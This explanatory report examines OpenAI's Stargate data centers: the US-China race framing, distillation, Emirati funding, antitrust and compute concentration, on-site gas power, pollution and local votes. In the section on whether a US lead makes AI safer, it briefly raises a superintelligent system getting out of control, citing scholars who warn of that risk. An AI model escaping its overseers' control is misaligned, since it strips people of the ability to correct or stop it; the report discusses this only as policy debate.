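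One disputed explanation for the narrowing gap is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this soon after R1 came out. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing it on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' outputs to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

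If the US official is right, Chinese companies will get some of the benefit of Stargate's compute. Critics of the race framing wrote in Lawfare that AI knowledge leaks so easily that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. Distillation has limits, though, because a company that relies on copying a stronger model has trouble getting ahead of it.

A lead of a few months might still be worth a great deal. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage only if the AI's capabilities improved extremely fast. If they improved gradually, other countries could keep up. The United States has a lead, and compute helps it keep that lead, but how much a few months matter depends on how fast AI will improve, and nobody has been able to test predictions about that.

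### Emirati money and Stargate UAE

SoftBank and MGX, both foreign, were to supply half of the partners' own money. The US government can still regulate a foreign-funded data center in Texas and control where its chips go, which is what matters most for a US lead over China. But MGX is a state-backed fund whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. His government therefore has a stake in a project that OpenAI presented as protecting American national security.

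Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and its partners announced in May 2025, is harder to reconcile with the original claim. The Emirati company G42, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, agreed to build a 1 GW data center in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The first 200 MW were due in 2026. OpenAI also announced smaller Stargate projects in Norway and Britain in 2025.

David Sacks has defended exports of AI technology by defining victory as when "the world runs on the American technology stack", including American chips and models, as Transformer quotes him. Phenomenal World (2025) described exporting that stack as the administration's new priority. On this view, a gigawatt of data center capacity in Abu Dhabi helps the United States because the Emirates might otherwise buy from China. The US Commerce Department said that the Emirates would also finance American data centers at least as large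 as their own.

But OpenAI has argued elsewhere that "abundant compute on US soil" is essential to US leadership. A data center abroad does not provide that, and the host government could seize it or restrict its use. G42 had also used Huawei equipment before promising to phase it out, so some US officials worried that China might get access to the chips. The overseas sites may help OpenAI's business and American exports, but they are weak evidence that the US lead depends on building at home.

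### What would exist without Stargate?

Large American data centers were coming under either president, though Ellison told Trump at the White House that the project would "simply be impossible" without him, and Son said the partners would not have gone ahead if Trump had lost. Work in Abilene was already under way, and Joe Biden had signed an order a week before leaving office to lease federal land for gigawatt-scale AI data centers, Just Security noted.

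Trump also claimed that Stargate and other new investment "normally would have gone to China or other countries". That is unlikely for Stargate, because US law barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to China.

Other American users would probably have taken some of Stargate's capacity anyway, as Microsoft did with the space next to Abilene that OpenAI had turned down. Other companies built Colossus 2 and the New Carlisle campus without help from Stargate. As long as advanced chips are scarce, some of those that go to OpenAI would otherwise have gone to its American competitors.

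The case that Stargate has added capacity is stronger at the six sites begun after the announcement, where several developers are building their own power plants instead of competing for grid power. In Ohio, OpenAI's lease and Nvidia's guarantee probably made lenders more willing to finance a campus that SB Energy was already planning. Stargate has therefore probably brought some American capacity forward and added some that nobody else would have built, but not all of the 9 GW is a gain for the United States.

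### Would a US lead make AI safer or freer?

In a July 2024 Washington Post essay, Altman argued that a democratic vision for AI had to prevail over an authoritarian one. The worry behind this is reasonable, and even Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race, accept that superintelligence could help a dictatorship last indefinitely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that a comfortable lead would also help with safety, because a country could give up part of it to spend time making its systems safe, while a country only just ahead might not dare to slow down.

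Aschenbrenner's plan works only if whoever leads the race is willing to slow down. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI but has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would do what people intend. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator in the United States.

Katzke and Futerman start from a belief held by supporters of a race, that superintelligence would let its first owner defeat any other military, even one with nuclear weapons. If that were true, China would have good reason to sabotage or attack an American project before it was finished. It would hold back only if it did not understand the danger, did not know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself. A site like Abilene can hardly be kept secret, since researchers can follow its construction on satellite images. A system that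 could defeat a superpower would also threaten its owner if it got out of control. Even under control, it would give the few people in charge more power than democratic checks could easily contain.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers that both hold back, and races only because it expects the other to race. If they are right, mutual inspections would be more useful than a bigger lead.

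Supporters of competition share some of these fears. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that officials in a race might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Yet Schmidt has told Congress that America needs energy "in all forms" to win the race, and on the day Stargate was announced, Wang ran a newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War". They want the United States to compete, but they think a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence would invite sabotage.

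These objections apply only partly to Stargate. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the ordinary pursuit of a technological advantage, and data centers that run chatbots and coding tools for paying customers belong mostly to the latter. Still, Son named superintelligence as the goal while standing next to the president, and Chinese officials may have believed him. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. If they are right, China has less reason to attack, but the case for the United States to hurry is also weaker.

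There is also reason to doubt that China is racing to AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that American companies are racing to AGI while China pursues long-term development. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he called the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer, in an article that draws on research done with him, found no mention of AGI in the AI+ Initiative, China's main national AI plan. The plan concentrates on using AI throughout the economy. In its latest five-year plan, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has not combined the country's compute into one large project.

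However, China has aimed since 2017 to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Public plans also reveal little about what a government might be doing in secret. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that China is clearly racing to build AGI, but Chinese leaders could change their minds, and Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race will push them to do so.

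Framing AI as a race with China has already affected safety policy. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Sacks cited DeepSeek-R1 as proof that Trump was right to cancel Biden's order on AI safety. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. By 2026, the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Transformer.

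## Who controls the computing power, and who bears the cost of powering it?

Trump presented Stargate as a national project, but OpenAI is the user at all seven US sites and decides what the computers do. Governments have still helped. Tully (2025) noted in *AI rivals like OpenAI, Nvidia, and Oracle are collaborating to build 'Stargate'* that Michigan is giving its site a big tax break. According to OpenAI, part of the Ohio campus will stand on land that the Department of Energy controls. Critics object that this support helps a few companies tighten their control over computing power that many others need. University researchers and small AI companies can rarely build data centers, so they rent chips from cloud companies and will pay more if those companies stop competing.

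### The antitrust objection

Madhavi Singh, an antitrust researcher at Yale Law School, made the most detailed legal case in her paper "Stargate or StarGatekeepers?". As Tully summarizes it, she finds plenty of competition among AI models and apps but very little in the chips and cloud services they run on. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have 70 percent of the cloud market, and Nvidia has 80 to 95 percent of the market for graphics chips. Stargate then made partners of several of the few competitors in these markets.

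Singh relies on two laws. Under the Clayton Act, a court can block a joint venture that will probably harm competition, even if it has done no harm yet. Her example is Oracle, which used to put pressure on Microsoft by charging less and might now match its prices. The Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade", and Singh argues that companies which should decide separately what chips to design might start deciding together. Microsoft, for instance, might stop developing chips that compete with Nvidia's and Arm's.

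This case is weaker because the joint venture never started operating, and because Nvidia, Arm and Microsoft were never going to own shares in it. The companies also still compete. Microsoft is designing its own chips, and OpenAI now buys compute from more suppliers than it did before Stargate. Singh replies that technology markets often look competitive at first, until companies realize they can earn more by not competing, which might happen here but is still a prediction.

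Her concerns fit the separate deals that replaced the joint venture somewhat better. Nvidia sells the chips, guarantees part of OpenAI's rent in Ohio and has invested in the landlord. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), it also agreed in a letter of intent to coordinate its technology plans with OpenAI's, and it holds 9.3 percent of Nebius, another cloud company. When chips are scarce, Nvidia has a reason to favor customers it has invested in. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues that such partnerships are most likely an efficient division of labor, in which large companies supply money and computers while developers build models. Stargate fits that description well, since lenders would not finance OpenAI alone.

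An antitrust challenge is unlikely to reach court soon. Singh told Tully that the project's federal backing makes a federal investigation improbable, and nobody used the word "antitrust" during a three-and-a-half-hour Senate hearing with Altman in May 2025.

### Control by one company or by a few

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI put the worldwide total at about 16 million, so OpenAI's share was around 11 percent. The estimate for Google DeepMind was 1.58 million, but the ranges overlap so much that it may have used more than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI owned almost none of the compute it used because it rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

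Ownership is much more concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Stargate cannot explain much of the increase in the five companies' share, because only two buildings at Abilene were running by the end of 2025. But Oracle will own the chips at five of the seven Stargate sites, so the program will add to that share.

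Stargate will probably have a modest share of the world's AI computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the amount of compute added each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the world's total grows as fast, it will go from 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 to roughly 300 million by the end of 2028, and Stargate's seven sites will have about 6 percent of it. Growth could easily slow, which would make their share larger.

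OpenAI's competitors have also kept up in construction. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana passed 1 GW in March 2026, months before Abilene could have, and SpaceX runs the largest site and rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. One company therefore seems unlikely to control AI compute. There is a real danger that about half a dozen companies will, but it would exist without Stargate. The American government could do more about this than any other, because 72 percent of the compute shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States.

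### Why developers build their own power plants

Data centers have traditionally bought electricity from the local utility, but getting connected became slow as requests piled up. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, a June 2026 article from a company that tracks energy projects, reported that the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia had grown from two years to as much as seven. Ohio's largest utility stopped taking requests.

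Stargate's developers decided to generate electricity on site. Five months before the White House announcement, Crusoe applied to build a 360 MW gas plant at Abilene, and Texas approved it in six days. Utilities usually choose combined-cycle gas turbines, which use their waste heat to make more electricity, but the wait for those had reached seven years. Crusoe instead ordered turbines derived from jet engines, ten in December 2024 and 19 more in June 2025. When jet-derived turbines also became hard to get, Vantage turned to hundreds of piston engines for Shackelford County.

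According to Cleanview, Stargate's developers are building a total of 6.8 GW of on-site power. That exceeds the peak demand of every American city except New York. No other AI company has relied as heavily on generating power on site.

Crusoe finished the first two buildings at Abilene in 12 months, the fastest construction Cleanview had measured. The next two, planned for March 2026, were still not online in June. When Amazon's Indiana campus, which uses the grid, passed 1 GW, it had about five times as much capacity as Abilene. Cleanview concludes that the grid beat Abilene's gas plants. That is true of these two sites, but the article does not show that the gas plants delayed buildings 3 and 4. A developer who joins a seven-year grid queue today also can't repeat what Amazon did.

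### What on-site power costs

Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told Stanford students that the company's data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants. Cleanview compares this with $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt for a typical "powered shell", a data center building without its chips. Crusoe does not own the chips at Abilene, so its figure probably leaves them out too.

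The difference of $8.2 billion to $10.2 billion does not measure the extra cost of on-site power, because the lower figure includes no power plant. A company on the grid pays for power plants and transmission lines gradually, through its electricity bills. Crusoe pays for its plants at the start and then has to buy gas for them. Finding out which is cheaper would require adding up the full cost of buildings and electricity over many years, which Cleanview does not do. Its article supports only the conclusion that on-site power requires far more money before a data center opens.

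On-site power may be worth its cost. Spread over five years and 4.5 GW, OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle comes to a little over $13 billion in revenue per gigawatt each year, though most of that has to pay for chips. If on-site power lets a site open three years earlier, it brings forward about $40 billion in revenue per gigawatt. But if the plants run late or break down, the developer loses that advantage after spending the money. Abilene's winter outage, which involved both power and cooling equipment, was an early example.

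### Shackelford County's gas engines

Vantage's campus in Shackelford County will depend on a gas plant that another company, VoltaGrid, is building. VoltaGrid's first permit allowed 210 engines and 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs. Vantage started all ten buildings anyway, betting that Texas would approve the rest.

In September 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to pause every permit related to data centers. Six weeks later, he lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a longer pause until the state had stricter rules. *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026) used the state's permit database to show that approvals resumed in mid-November, while Abbott was still in office. The consumer group Public Citizen called this a "lame-duck data center rush" and complained that the regulator had not told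 the public.

VoltaGrid got its full permit on November 19. The permit replaces the first one and allows 620 engines with a combined capacity of 2,582 MW, according to *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026). This is almost 30 percent more than the 2.0 GW planned for the campus. A site that does not rely on the grid needs spare engines because some will always be out of service for repairs.

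Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027, and has said she cannot stop data centers that already have their permits, so her pause would come too late to affect Shackelford County. It could matter more for later projects, though Thomas expects Texas to approve another 4 to 8 GW before she takes over. Texas data centers already have permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas power, nearly a third of the capacity of the state's operating gas plants. Developers have built or started only about 3 GW of it, and some of the rest may never find a customer.

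### New Mexico's blocked pipeline

Project Jupiter, the Stargate site in Doña Ana County, would use Bloom Energy fuel cells that run on natural gas. In March 2026, New Mexico's State Land Office blocked a pipeline that would have delivered the gas. Environmental groups have also asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to allow more time for public comment. Cleanview warned that the project could fall years behind if the groups succeed.

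The technology is also unproven at this size. Bloom's fuel cells have mostly powered single businesses that need a few megawatts, and Project Jupiter would be about 2,400 times as large as an office park that Bloom features on its website. Oracle's September warning about power delays makes Cleanview's concern look justified. If the buildings are finished before the gas arrives, Oracle might have to pay rent on data centers it can't power.

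### Air and water

At Abilene, the power plant is about 500 yards from the home of Omaira Garcia, who said nobody told her about the project until well after construction began. The Texas Tribune's *Planned Texas data centers could emit significant pollution* (2026), a story by the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight, reported that Texas has let data centers start new sources of pollution without public notice or an environmental review. The data centers use permits for minor polluters that are common among dry cleaners, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used*. Crusoe responded that its investments are paying for fire trucks, school expansions and better roads in the city.

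The developers have installed ten gas turbines and 62 backup diesel generators at Abilene, and have asked to add 41 turbines and 18 generators. The enlarged plant could power more than a million homes, and would emit more greenhouse gas each year than nearly 2 million cars. Some of the power would probably go to Microsoft's part of the campus.

The Texas Tribune also added up the permits for nine gas plants tied to Texas data centers and found that they allow more than 130 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, as much as 35 coal plants emit. Real emissions are usually lower than permits allow, and some of the plants may never open, but even half of that total would exceed what most countries emit.

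Law360's *AI Data Centers Accused Of Skirting Enviro Permits In Texas* reported that two environmental groups sued Vantage and VoltaGrid, the companies behind the Shackelford County site, in federal court for using these fast-track permits, which are meant for minor polluters. The lawsuit probably concerns a smaller project, since its power would supply only about a fifth of San Antonio's homes. If the groups win, other data centers that used such permits could face challenges too.

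Water is a smaller problem at Abilene than many people assume, because the cooling system recirculates the same water through sealed pipes. OpenAI says that filling the system takes about two Olympic swimming pools of water per building, or 16 for the whole campus. After that, the company expects cooling to use about as much water each year as four average households. This estimate is OpenAI's own and doesn't cover the rest of the site. Sealed cooling also needs more electricity than evaporative cooling, so saving water increases the demand for power.

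### Electricity bills and the November votes

When a utility expects a large new customer, it may have to build power plants and transmission lines years in advance. It normally recovers the money from all its customers. If the data center opens late or not at all, households can end up paying for equipment nobody needs. On-site plants avoid much of this risk because the developer pays for them, although developers then compete with utilities for gas and turbines. The worry about higher bills therefore applies most to the Stargate sites in Wisconsin and Michigan, which will use the grid. Neither is running yet, so Stargate has probably had little effect on bills so far.

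Voters are still worried. *The midterms didn't stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it* (Gioino, 2026) cites a poll in which more than 70 percent of Americans said they would oppose a data center near them, most often because of rising power prices. In July 2026, protesters gathered against the Stargate site in Saline Township, Michigan. Politicians from both parties have responded. Abbott, a Republican, paused new grid connections for data centers in August, before his September order. That left on-site power as the main option for new data centers in Texas until he paused permits for it too.

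Data centers were on the ballot in about 40 places that November. By the morning after the vote, Gioino had counted about 28 successful measures in 25 localities, all against data centers. *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’* (Sataua, 2026) cited a fuller count from the election website Ballotpedia, in which 40 of 41 measures across ten states went against developers.

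Gioino argues that people voted for limits, not bans. Some of the measures support her. In Perry, Ohio, 87 percent of voters chose to make large developers who want tax breaks post financial guarantees and meet noise limits. Grove City now requires a public vote on big projects. But Sunbury banned data centers over 25 MW, which still allows a small server building but rules out anything resembling Stargate's Abilene site, which is almost 50 times that size.

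### OpenAI's National Community Compact

OpenAI published its response, the National Community Compact, two days after the election, though it told Fortune that it had been working on the document for months. OpenAI promises to pay for the electricity and grid equipment that its campuses need, and to post financial guarantees before major spending begins so that other customers do not have to pay if it delays or cancels a project. It also plans to commission independent noise studies, report water and electricity use, and stop requiring officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before negotiating.

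Gioino reported that the promise to pay for power covers only campuses that OpenAI "owns and operates". EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) adds that it applies to future campuses. Other companies own all seven Stargate sites and the Ohio data center, so the promise, read literally, covers none of them. OpenAI told Fortune that it already follows these practices at its campuses, so it may do more than the wording requires, but residents of Saline Township or Port Washington could not hold it to those practices.

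OpenAI's earlier statements were less restrictive. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026) described a January promise to protect residents from the energy costs of OpenAI's data centers. OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026), published that month, covered "our Stargate campuses", even though other companies own them. In August, OpenAI's chief technology officer for compute, Ruddarraju (2026), wrote to Abbott that AI infrastructure in general "should pay its own way".

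At the existing sites, Oracle, SoftBank or the developer will probably pay for power first and pass the cost on to OpenAI. Whether households also pay depends on the terms each utility and its state regulator set. OpenAI has offered some extra help outside the compact. In Ohio, it plans a separate local agreement and has promised yearly reports on water and energy use. In Effingham County, Georgia, it has committed $80 million beyond its taxes, including $4.8 million for free school meals. OpenAI's *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program* also describes plans for future campuses to use less electricity when the grid is under strain, which could spare utilities from building plants they would need only a few days a year.

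Some observers doubt that any of this will change people's minds. OpenAI now calls its data centers "compute campuses", and Allen Adamson, a brand strategist, told Sataua, "You can't rename your way out of a problem." OpenAI's proposal for industry-wide rules may matter more to people who live near Stargate sites, because the rules, if states adopted them, would protect residents no matter who owned the data center. Perry's voters have already done this on a small scale by requiring financial guarantees from any large developer that wants a tax break.
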